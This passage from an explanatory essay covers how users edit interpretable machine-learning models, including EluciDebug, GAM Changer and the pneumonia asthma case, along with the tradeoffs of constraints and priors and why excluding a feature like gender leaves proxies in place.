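EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating the virtual counts whenever the training data changes. It keeps the ratio of p to F fixed for the edited word, and the ratio of Σp to ΣF fixed for the whole folder. When the folder holds ten times as much text, p for "hockey" rises from 10 to 100 and Σp rises from 109 to 1,090. The probability is still (100 + 30)/(1,090 + 2,000) = 4.2%. The ratio is undefined if F is zero, so a word that Alice adds before it has appeared in any sports message needs a separate rule. The design follows from the researchers' principle that a system should always honour its user's feedback.

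### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible at separating newsgroup messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full version, and the other 37 used one that only let them label messages and showed no explanations.

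| Average per participant | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| Words added | 34.5 | not possible |
| Words deleted | 8.2 | not possible |
| Words re-weighted | 18.3 | not possible |
| Final F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score after retraining on the labels with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

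People who could edit features trained a better classifier with about a quarter as many labels. They also scored 52% higher on a test of understanding, which used short invented messages and asked which topic the classifier would choose and why. The researchers graded only the reasons. Most of the difference in scores came from words with no obvious link to a topic, which the labels-only group often missed. Few people in either group realised that the number of messages in each folder also affected the prediction, although the full version showed this in a chart.

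The advantage in accuracy depended partly on a design choice. The program started with only ten words to keep the bar chart manageable. In the labels-only group, it kept using ten words, which it reselected after every label. In the other group, participants' additions and deletions left them with about 36 words on average.

After the sessions, the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on their labels alone, this time with every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group now scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The full-version group also did slightly better than it had with feature edits and a short vocabulary (0.85). Nobody tested feature edits with the full vocabulary, which might have done better still.

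Feature editing can still be useful despite this result. The labels-only group had labelled far more messages, and it was never ahead when the researchers compared classifiers after the same number of user actions. Someone with 1,185 messages about two familiar sports can label 182 of them in half an hour. Alice doesn't have 182 messages from Bob, so a few edits to the word list are likely to work better for her.

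### Redrawing a curve

A single weight works well for a word but often badly for a number. Both a very low and a very high body temperature are dangerous, and no single weight can express that. A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The constant β₀ sets the starting score. The curve f₁ gives the points that each value of feature x₁ adds or subtracts, and the other curves do the same for their features. In a model that predicts whether a patient will die, the score is the logarithm of the odds of death. A score of −2.2 means a 10% risk, and one extra point raises the risk to about 23%. A doctor can see from the temperature curve how many points a fever adds, and can redraw any part of the curve that looks wrong.

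Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 46 features. They also included joint effects for ten pairs of features, each of which a person can inspect as a heat map. The readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones they tried on the same data. In 85.7% of comparisons between a patient who died and one who survived, it gave the patient who died the higher risk, compared with 84.6% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

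Readable curves can still mislead someone who doesn't know how a hospital recorded its data. The heart rate curve hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute, but the data contained no patients in that range because the hospitals had recorded every normal heart rate as zero. A doctor who redrew that part of the curve would be editing a region where the model had learned nothing.

A model's size also limits how much of it people can check. Caruana and colleagues trained another model, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Nobody is likely to check thousands of curves, so the researchers examined the ones that mattered most for individual patients.

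### The asthma patients

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real but dangerous to act on. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they survived more often than average. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it might send these patients home, where they would be at much higher risk.

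The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers could have dealt with the asthma problem in those too, for example by deleting the feature and retraining. They decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what other problems the networks had. A network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let anyone see the weight and change it.

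Caruana and colleagues' additive model learned the pattern again. In its curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, two patterns that the earlier project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

### Two ways to repair the model

One repair is to set the asthma term to zero. Caruana and colleagues shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the model's predictions overall. The other terms stay as they are. A doctor can also redraw the asthma term so that asthma raises the risk.

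Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, also suggest repairing the model by adding the feature whose absence caused the problem. None of the 46 features recorded how quickly or intensively a hospital treated the patient, so asthma served as a stand-in for good care. If the data showed whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, a retrained model would probably learn that asthma on its own raises the risk, though they did not test this.

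An example with invented numbers shows how the repairs differ. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death with prompt intensive care and a 20% risk without it. In the data, 90% of asthma patients received prompt care, so their overall death rate is 6.5%. Suppose also that the patients who got prompt care are exactly those who visited a specialist.

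| Model | Predicted risk, asthma patient with prompt care | Predicted risk, asthma patient without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Asthma term set to zero | About 10% | About 10% |
| Asthma term redrawn upwards, if the doctor guesses correctly | 20% | 20% |
| Specialist feature added, model retrained | 5% | 20% |
| Actual risk | 5% | 20% |

Setting the asthma term to zero is quick and needs no new data, but the model then assigns asthma no added risk. It still predicts only half the true risk for the patients who most need admission. Redrawing the term can correct that, but the doctor has to supply a number that the data doesn't contain.

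The added feature gives the most accurate predictions, but it requires information the hospital may never have collected. It also depends on the 10% of asthma patients who went without prompt care. If every asthma patient had received it, the model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment.

Adding the feature could also shift the original problem to patients who have seen a specialist. The retrained model gives them a low risk, partly because hospitals treated such patients intensively. A hospital that sent them home because of the low score would deny them the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive. To use this model safely for admissions, staff would have to look at the risk predicted for each patient without prompt care, even if the patient would normally get it.

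Testing on held-out patients from the same data can't show which repair is safest. Those patients received the same care as the training patients, so the original model's mistake improves its score.

### GAM Changer

Editing an additive model used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which was built so that doctors and other experts could edit these models in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or set it to zero. The user can also make the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

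A team of researchers and a doctor used the tool to edit the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they called a cautious first step because asthma may well increase the risk. They also changed the curve for age. It dropped so sharply after 100 that the oldest patients appeared to be as safe as people 30 years younger. The drop could have been due to chance in a small sample, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The team had no strong evidence that these patients were safer, so they raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy on all the patients in the tool fell by only 0.0004. Among the 28 patients the edit affected, the model misclassified two more survivors as likely to die.

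Editing a second model, which predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, took a lot of medical judgement. The predicted risk rose and fell erratically as breathing rate increased above normal for a child's age. The doctor smoothed this out with the tool that makes the smallest change, because a straight line would also have removed a flat stretch where many children have milder conditions, such as bronchiolitis, and don't need sepsis treatment. For very low blood pressure, where many readings were probably errors, the doctor raised the predicted risk because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they would have edited differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

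After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, those in the selected part of the curve or a subgroup such as women. It also lists other features on which the affected patients are unusual. For example, when the team edited the risk for the oldest patients, the tool showed that most of them were women. It keeps a history of edits, lets users undo them and requires a review before saving. Wang and colleagues warn that these safeguards cannot stop someone from adding a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating the model. They planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but had not yet measured whether the edits improved care.

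Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, though they were volunteers who already used additive models at work. Several were already changing models for practical reasons. Two needed to remove strange patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and at one workplace a legal team decided which features a model could use.

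The seven participants disagreed about what to change. The model gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one of them arguing that people shouldn't get lower scores for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

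The other participant who raised the scores was comfortable doing so because other features in the model, such as the number of open accounts, would still reflect a lack of experience with credit. A lender who wanted inexperience to have no effect on the decision would have to find those features and edit their curves too.

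## When the user's edit and the data disagree

Someone who redraws a curve in a finished model gets exactly that change. But many interactive systems keep learning after an edit, and the training examples may contradict the edit. Suppose Alice tells her email program that the word "draft" is a sign of project mail, because her team writes a lot of drafts. So far, four out of five of her messages containing the word are about hockey, where teams pick new players in a draft. The program's designer has to decide how much weight to give her advice relative to those messages.

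### Hard rules, soft constraints and priors

An edit can enter a model as a hard rule, which training can never break, or as a soft constraint, which training can break with a penalty. It can also enter as a prior, a starting assumption that the program combines with the data as if the assumption came from earlier examples.

Suppose the program takes Alice's advice to mean that at least 80% of messages containing "draft" belong in the project folder. In her actual mail the figure stays at 20%. Under a hard rule, the program's estimate, p, can't fall below 80%. Under a soft constraint, the program picks the p that maximises

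fit(p) − 50 · (amount by which p falls short of 0.8)

Here fit(p) is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the folders Alice used, and 50 is a penalty the designer chose. With a prior, the program adds ten imaginary messages to its counts, eight of them in the project folder.

| Messages containing "draft" | Hard rule | Soft constraint | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
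| 100 | 80% | 31% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 21% | 21% |

With ten messages, the soft constraint holds completely, because the penalty for breaking it is larger than the improvement in fit. With 100 messages, the fit counts ten times as much and the penalty is unchanged, so the constraint no longer holds. The prior loses influence from the first message. A designer can prevent this by making the penalty or the number of imaginary messages grow with the data, as EluciDebug does with its word counts.

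Which of these works best depends on why Alice's advice conflicts with her mail. If she had forgotten about hockey, a hard rule would keep misfiling messages for as long as she used the program. If the hockey draft is over until next year, her advice describes her future mail better than her old messages do, and the program should follow it.

### Why a system should honour feedback

EluciDebug follows the principle that a system should always honour feedback, because Kulesza and colleagues argue that people stop correcting a system that seems to disregard them. They cite a study of home thermostats that learn a schedule from their owners' adjustments. One owner called his thermostat "arrogant" because it overrode his settings. But another had the opposite problem when he turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and the thermostat learned this as a lasting preference.

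Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can be hard to honour because a new label can contradict an old one, and labels can contradict edits to features. They also accept that users' feedback sometimes makes the model's predictions worse, so EluciDebug lets people undo any number of changes to its word list.

*Digging into user control* (2020) offers some evidence that people stop using systems that respond too little to their edits. Its participants organised complaints about airlines with one of three interactive programs, which differed in how closely they followed edits. People using the least responsive program noticed the difference and stopped after an average of 31 minutes, compared with 33 and 35 minutes for the other two. Slow updates probably don't explain this, because people used the slowest program longest. But the gap is small and only just statistically significant,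 and the task lasted a single session, so the study doesn't show whether people would abandon their own email program after months in which their edits had no effect.

### Turning advice into constraints or examples

In 2007, 13 students marked up printed emails with suggestions. They never saw these carried out, but the researchers later used some of them to retrain a naive Bayes classifier. They turned each of these suggestions into a constraint. For example, a word the student had promoted had to count in favour of the chosen folder. They then trained the classifier by finding the weights that best fitted the data within those constraints.

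Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues found in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008) that this either lowered accuracy or barely improved it. Some constraints changed nothing because the classifier already satisfied them. For example, it had already learned that "enron" was a sign of Enron News before students suggested it. Other constraints restricted the weights so much that they forced poor values elsewhere.

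The researchers then tried a method they call user co-training, which turns advice into training examples:

1. For each folder, the program keeps a list of the words the user has chosen, with a weight between 0 and 2 for each.
2. It goes through the unlabelled messages and adds up the weights of the chosen words that appear in each one, separately for every folder.
3. It subtracts the second-highest folder total from the highest. A large gap means that the user's words point clearly to one folder.
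4. It takes the ten messages with the largest gaps, labels them with the winning folder and adds them to the training data for naive Bayes.

If Alice gives "hockey" a weight of 2 for sports and "deadline" a weight of 0.8 for project, a message containing both has a gap of 1.2 in favour of sports. A message containing only "hockey" has a gap of 2 and is more likely to become a training example. Her advice can therefore affect how the model treats other words in those messages, but enough real examples can outweigh it.

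To test the method, Stumpf and colleagues gave 43 students 40 minutes with an email program that had learned from 50 messages in five folders. The students could correct folders, add or delete keywords and increase a keyword's weight. Data corruption destroyed 13 of the logs, leaving 30. In 60% of cases, the student's classifier was more accurate than one trained on the same messages with correct labels and no keyword advice. The largest improvement was 54% and the largest drop was 46%.

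Some of this variation came from the students. They were filing a stranger's mail, and their choices matched the original owner's only 64% of the time. Those who took longer between messages tended to get better results. The classifier was also unstable with so few examples. In one case, adding a 51st training message made it misclassify almost every message in a folder it had mostly classified correctly before.

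Sixteen students complained that the program learned too little from their feedback, and 12 complained that it learned too much. The program highlighted changed predictions in red, and one small edit could turn most of the inbox red. Giving edits more influence would have helped the first group but annoyed the second.

### Measuring control in topic models

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a system has followed an edit, because a system that faithfully follows a bad edit will perform badly. Kumar and colleagues designed a separate measure and used it to compare ways of editing topic models.

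A topic model finds themes in a collection of unlabeled documents. It represents each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. People usually see only the most probable words, such as "court, law, justice, rights, legal", and have to infer the theme from them.

One common way to train such a model is Gibbs sampling. The program goes through the collection many times and reassigns every occurrence of every word to a topic at random, with better-fitting topics more likely. The chance of assigning word w in document d to topic t is proportional to

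(n_dt + α) · (n_wt + β) / (n_t + Vβ)

Here n_dt is the number of other words in the document that currently belong to the topic, n_wt is how often this word belongs to the topic elsewhere, n_t is the topic's total number of words, and V is the size of the vocabulary. α and β are small virtual counts, like those in naive Bayes. A word therefore tends to join a topic that is already common in its document and contains other occurrences of that word.

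Kumar and colleagues built three systems that respond to an edit by erasing the assignments it affects, adding the user's information and continuing to train. Two of the systems use priors. When the user adds a word to a topic, these systems raise β for that word until it is roughly level with the topic's top word. One trains by Gibbs sampling and the other by variational inference, which approximates the probabilities directly instead of using random assignments.

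The third system uses constraints with Gibbs sampling. When the user adds a word to a topic, the system multiplies the word's chance of joining any other topic by 0.00000001. This is technically a soft constraint, and multiplying by zero would make it a hard rule.

The control score for edits to a topic's words compares how far a word moved in the ranking with how far it should have moved:

control = actual change in rank / expected change in rank

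A score of 1 means the system did exactly what the user asked, and a negative score means the word moved the wrong way. For a removed document, the score uses the topic's ranking of documents. For a new topic, the score is the share of the user's chosen words that appear in the topic. The scores for splitting and merging topics are similar measures based on where the words end up.

The researchers simulated all the users, with 7,000 articles from the *Guardian* newspaper, 500 in each of 14 categories. A "good" user found a topic that mixed several categories and edited it towards its most common category, for example by removing a football article from a topic mostly about law. A "random" user made edits without purpose. Each simulated user made each kind of edit 100 times in each system.

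The researchers also measured coherence, which is higher when a topic's top 20 words often occur together in Wikipedia. The table gives the good user's results. The coherence columns compare the two systems that use Gibbs sampling, which differ only in how they add the edit to the model.

| Edit | Control: constraints | Control: priors, Gibbs | Control: priors, variational | Coherence change (× 10,000): constraints | Coherence change (× 10,000): priors, Gibbs |
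|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +5.4 | +3.0 |
| Remove a document | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Merge two topics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | +6.3 | −0.4 |
| Add a word | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| Create a topic | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −6.6 | −11 |
| Split a topic | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 | +1.9 | −7.9 |
| Change the word order | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.6 | −1.0 |

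Priors give users substantially more control than constraints when an edit promotes words. Constraints have a much weaker advantage in topic quality. They did better on five of the seven edits, but no average change in coherence exceeded 0.0013 on a scale from −1 to 1. Results also varied more between runs than between the two systems.

### Why a strict constraint can have little effect

A constraint can be nearly unbreakable and still give less control than a prior. Kumar and colleagues explain this with the example of a user who wants to add "injustice" to a topic about law. The word starts in 1,035th place. The constraint system moves it to 631st, while the prior system with Gibbs sampling moves it to first. If the user expected first place, the constraint system's control score is 404/1,034, or 0.39.

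The constraint can only change which topic a word's existing occurrences are assigned to. Suppose "court" occurs 900 times in the law topic and "injustice" occurs five times in the whole collection. Even if the constraint moves all five to the law topic, "injustice" will still rank far below "court". The prior adds nearly 900 imaginary occurrences of "injustice", so it can put the word at the top of the topic's list, where the articles alone would never place it. Removing a word needs no extra occurrences, so constraints do it perfectly.

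The difference is greatest when the random user tries to create a topic from unrelated words. With constraints, only 8% of the chosen words appeared in the new topic, compared with 98% and 100% in the two prior systems. The constraint system therefore had a very low control score, but the prior systems had high scores for a topic that didn't describe the articles. Someone seeing that topic might wrongly believe that the collection contained that theme.

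### Warning the user

Kumar and colleagues end by asking how a system should tell users that their wishes don't match reality, and suggest that control may be undesirable in such cases. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) goes further and argues that giving people control over a model they don't understand can be dangerous.

*A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a mistaken edit. A user adds "apple" to a topic about technology, but in this collection the word refers to fruit. If the system follows the edit, it assigns the occurrences of "apple" in articles about fruit to the technology topic. This raises that topic's count in those articles (n_dt in the formula above), so the system becomes more likely to assign words such as "orchard" to the topic too, and the one wrong word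 can spoil the whole topic.

Their system tries to prevent such mistakes by suggesting words before the user makes an edit. It finds the documents relevant to a topic and scores each word v in them:

score(v) = P_R(v) · log(P_R(v) / P_C(v))

P_R is the word's share of the text in the relevant documents, and P_C is its share of the whole collection. A word scores zero if it is equally common in both. If "apple" is rarer in articles about technology than elsewhere, its score is negative and the system won't suggest it. The user can still add it, then return to any earlier version of the model if the result is bad.

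Fang and colleagues had 20 people try both this system and a version without the suggestions, the history of earlier models and the automatic topic names. People added 115 words in the full system, 56 of which were suggestions. They were more satisfied with the full system's final topics on one collection (4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2), but the difference on the other collection could have been due to chance. Because the full system had three extra features, the study can't show which one helped. It also didn't test whether suggestions stop people from making mistaken edits.

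EluciDebug has a simpler way to warn the user and still accept her edit. As she types a new word, it shows how many messages contain that word. Alice would see that "draft" appears in many hockey messages before she assigned it to the project folder. For a mistaken edit, this seems better than silently following or overruling her, because she has a chance to notice the problem and can still go ahead if she has a good reason.

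In another approach, the system proposes changes and the user decides. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025), a language model suggests three labels for each document, which the user can approve, revise or reject. The system then trains on the user's final labels. This prevents the language model from labelling a document without the user's consent, but the user's mistakes still go into the training data.

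### When fitting the data is not the aim

Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and a manager excludes applicants' gender from the model's features. The model fits the old decisions better with gender than without it, because the people who made them favoured men. The manager is excluding gender because it influenced those decisions, so a warning that the edit will reduce accuracy, though true, gives her no reason to change her mind.

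A prior is a poor way to carry out this edit. In a simple case, a prior belief that gender has no effect, worth k examples, leaves the feature with this share of the weight it would otherwise have had after n examples:

n / (n + k)

If the prior counts as much as 100 examples, gender keeps half its weight after 100 past decisions and 99% after 10,000. A soft constraint with a fixed penalty has the same problem, since training will violate it once doing so improves the fit by more than the penalty. The manager needs a hard rule that no amount of data can override.

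Accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether a system should resist a user's edit. Adding "apple" to the wrong topic and removing gender from a hiring model can both make a model fit its data less well. The two edits differ in why the user made them, and none of the systems described here collects that reason. An interface could let people mark an edit as either a belief about the data or a requirement. The system could then treat beliefs as priors, point out evidence against them, and enforce requirements as hard rules.

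The airline study suggests that a system unable to follow an edit could explain why, or could change only the displayed word list and leave the underlying model alone. Changing only the list might be harmless for someone tidying a list of topics, but for the hiring manager it would be worse than a refusal, because she would wrongly believe that the model had stopped using gender.

It would be more useful to warn her that other features, such as membership of a women's sports club, still reveal an applicant's gender. The control score would not show this. All three of Kumar and colleagues' systems scored 1.00 for removing a word, but the score measures only whether that word has dropped down the list. The remaining words may still bring the same documents into the topic.

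## Why a model can keep using an excluded feature

The hiring manager's model can still favour men after she removes gender from its features. An instruction not to use gender can mean at least four things, and whether her exclusion worked depends on which one she meant.

### Four meanings and how to test them

| What the user may mean | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature is not an input | Look at the list of features the model receives |
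| Changing the feature alone does not change the output | Swap its value, leave everything else as it was, and compare the outputs |
| The output does not reveal the feature | Try to predict the feature from the output, and compare the result with guessing |
| The model is as if it had never been trained with the feature | Retrain from scratch without the feature, and compare the two models' outputs on the same cases |

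The first test is the easiest and the weakest. A model that never receives gender as an input also passes the second test, because there is no gender value to swap. With either test, Alice would miss Bob's signature, which stays in the message when she changes the address.

The third test comes closest to what the hiring manager wants. Suppose half the applicants are women. If someone who sees only the model's scores can guess an applicant's gender correctly 80% of the time, the scores contain a lot of information about gender, wherever it came from. To run this test, the manager has to know the gender of at least some applicants.

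The fourth meaning applies the standard for machine unlearning to a feature instead of a set of examples. Training often involves chance, so retrained models will differ a little from one another, and a fair comparison uses several of them.

Legal and technical definitions of proxy discrimination differ in similar ways. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that some definitions depend on statistical relationships, some on causal effects and some on intentions. The swap test checks for a causal effect of the feature itself, and predicting the feature from the output checks for a statistical relationship. None of the four tests can detect intention, such as whether a lender picked postcode because it stands in for race.

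### How the proxy's weight grows

Linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features, shows exactly how a proxy takes over. Suppose the manager's model predicts the rating that past managers would have given an applicant:

rating = b₁ · x₁ + b₂ · x₂ + noise

Here x₁ is gender, and x₂ measures how many phrases typical of men's applications the applicant used. Both features are standardised, which means that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of men and women, x₁ is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. The correlation between the two features is r, so the best straight-line guess of gender from the phrases is r · x₂, and

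x₁ = r · x₂ + remainder

where the remainder has no correlation with x₂. Substituting this into the first equation gives

rating = (b₂ + b₁ · r) · x₂ + (b₁ · remainder + noise)

A model trained without gender can't predict anything in the second bracket, so it gives the phrases a weight of b₂ + b₁ · r, where b₁ · r is the proxy effect.

Suppose b₁ is 0.8, b₂ is 0 and r is 0.9. The past managers favoured men and ignored phrasing. When the company drops gender and retrains the model, the weight of the phrases rises from 0 to 0.72. The output is now a multiple of x₂, so its correlation with gender is still 0.9. Weld and Bansal describe the general pattern, in which training extracts as much signal as it can from the remaining features and so indirectly models the excluded ones.

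Under a common definition, used in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a proxy is a feature that correlates with the protected group and has a causal influence on the output. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapt this definition to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* and give algorithms for finding such proxies. The phrases had a weight of 0 in the original model, so by this definition they became a proxy only when the company excluded gender.

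### Zeroing a weight or retraining

Many models train with a penalty on large weights, which makes them more stable when features overlap. Ridge regression minimises

average squared error + λ · (w₁² + w₂²)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights the model learns and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty squares each weight, two moderate weights cost less than one large one. With λ at 0.1, training moves some of gender's weight to the phrases, and the weights become 0.58 and 0.18. The proxy is now at work before anyone has excluded anything.

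The company can then exclude gender by setting its weight to zero and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, or by retraining the model without gender.

| Model | Weight of gender | Weight of phrases | Gap between the average man's and woman's rating | Correlation of output with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, both features | 0.80 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| No penalty, retrained without gender | – | 0.72 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
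| Penalty, both features | 0.58 | 0.18 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| Penalty, gender's weight set to zero | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, retrained without gender | – | 0.65 | 1.18 | 0.90 |

Excluding gender and retraining without a penalty removes less than a fifth of the gap between men and women. With a penalty, setting gender's weight to zero without retraining shrinks the gap far more than retraining does. Retraining adjusts the remaining weights to recover the lost fit, and the phrases are the best features available for doing so.

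The fourth meaning of exclusion can therefore work against the third. The retrained model is by definition the one the company would have had if it had never recorded gender, and it still favours men. That standard suits someone who wants their data deleted, but it doesn't help an employer whose past decisions were biased.

Even a weight of 0.18 may do harm. If the company interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores, models with weights of 0.18 and 0.65 choose the same ten people, because no other feature can change the order. In a model that also used experience and qualifications, the smaller weight would matter less because those features could outweigh it.

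The second and third meanings can conflict too. The score x₂ − 0.9 · x₁, for example, has no correlation with gender, because the second term subtracts exactly the part of the phrasing that gender predicts. But it fails the swap test, because a woman scores 1.8 points higher than a man who submitted an identical application. As long as the score uses the phrases, the manager has to choose between giving identical applications the same score and keeping scores uncorrelated with gender.

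### Bob's signature

Alice's email program uses naive Bayes, which estimates each feature separately. In her original mail, Bob's address favoured sports by five to one. If Bob signs every message "Cheers, B." and nobody else does, the signature has the same counts and therefore the same ratio. The program multiplies the two ratios and treats a message from Bob as 25 times more typical of sports than of project mail.

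Excluding the address lowers the odds to five to one, and retraining doesn't change them. In naive Bayes, a proxy's weight doesn't grow when a user removes the original feature, because the proxy already had its full weight. Alice's exclusion helps, but the model may still classify Bob's message about a deadline as sports.

A program that adjusts all its weights together, as in logistic regression, behaves more like the hiring model. Suppose it gives the address and the signature a weight of 1 each towards sports, and "deadline" a weight of 1 towards project. If Alice sets the weight of the address to zero, Bob's message about a deadline scores equally for sports and project. When the program next retrains, the weight of the signature rises to nearly 2 and the message goes back to sports, although Alice has not changed anything else.

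She could exclude the signature as well, and then Bob's favourite expressions. Eventually she would come to "hockey", which also correlates with Bob but which she wants the program to use.

### Fairness through unawareness

Algorithmic fairness researchers call the simplest kind of exclusion "fairness through unawareness", in which the developer leaves out a protected attribute such as race or gender and treats the resulting decisions as fair. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that this reduces explicit bias but is generally not enough, because other features, such as a person's location, can carry the same information.

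*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) made an influential early case against simply excluding a protected attribute. It describes "redundant encoding", in which other data also reveal the attribute. For example, someone could delete the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile, but an earlier study had found that a man's friendships could indicate whether he was interested in men. When a decision draws on months or years of online activity, Dwork and colleagues write, group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history", so deleting any single item would not remove it. The people who run the system may not know that the encoding exists.

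*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) similarly distinguishes single features that reveal gender, such as the name on a résumé, from combinations of features that reveal it together, such as a browsing history. A user can find and exclude a name fairly easily, but she would have to delete most of a browsing history to be sure of removing every clue to her gender.

Dwork and colleagues propose to start from people instead of features. Someone first specifies a distance d between any two people, which is small if they are alike for the purpose of the decision. The system must then treat similar people similarly:

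difference in treatment of x and y ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes-or-no decision, if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Two applicants with the same skills would be at a distance of 0 and must have the same chance, however differently they phrase their applications. Nobody has to list every proxy, but someone has to decide how similar any two applicants are, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

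They also considered letting users of online services name attributes that the services should ignore when choosing what to show them. They saw the same danger of redundant encodings, and suggested offering users a menu of distance measures, each designed to protect certain attributes. They had not developed the idea further.

Hiding an attribute from the output may also fail to protect everyone who has it. Dwork and colleagues discuss an advertiser who must show an advertisement to the same share of HIV-positive people as of everyone else. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 people are HIV-positive, and 20 of those have AIDS. The advertiser shows the advertisement to 10% of each group, but all ten HIV-positive people who see it have AIDS. Because the rates are equal, nobody could tell from the advertisement who is HIV-positive, but half of the people with AIDS see it, compared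 with about 9% of everyone else.

### Amazon's hiring tool

A well-known example of a failed exclusion comes from Amazon. In 2014 the company began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars, according to a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The team trained 500 models for different jobs and locations to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. Most of the résumés, collected over ten years, came from men.

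By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to be neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

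Dastin's report does not prove that the edit failed, though people often cite the case as if it did. The report gives no measurements from before or after the edit, so it isn't clear how much bias remained. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

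The case does show how hard it would have been to exclude gender completely. Amazon could easily spot "women's" among the 50,000 terms, but "executed" has no obvious connection with gender. Removing every verb that men use more often would also have removed information about what applicants had done.

### Finding and measuring proxies

Lenders face the same problem on a larger scale, because laws against discrimination restrict what their models can use. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes how lenders commonly handle it, drawing partly on earlier interviews with people in the industry. Lenders review features using judgement and simple statistics, and some keep green, yellow and red lists. They usually remove features they identify as proxies, which makes the predictions less accurate.

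Correlation can be a poor guide for such lists. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are women, ten of them mention a women's club, and no man does. The correlation between mentioning a club and being a woman is only 0.10, because 490 women don't mention one. But every applicant who mentions one is a woman, and a model can penalise those ten people for it.

Sharma's test therefore looks for the value, or range of values, at which the group's share is highest. It flags the feature if that share reaches

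T = B · π / (1 − π + B · π)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times more common the value must be among group members than among others. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. If the lender required 95% for both, a value would have to be about 614 times more common in the smaller group before the test flagged it. The test would flag the women's club in the example, although a careful analyst would worry about relying on ten people.

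The test checks one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a group only in combination. Removing one feature from such a combination can even increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives an artificial example in which two features together act as a proxy. Removing one of them and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

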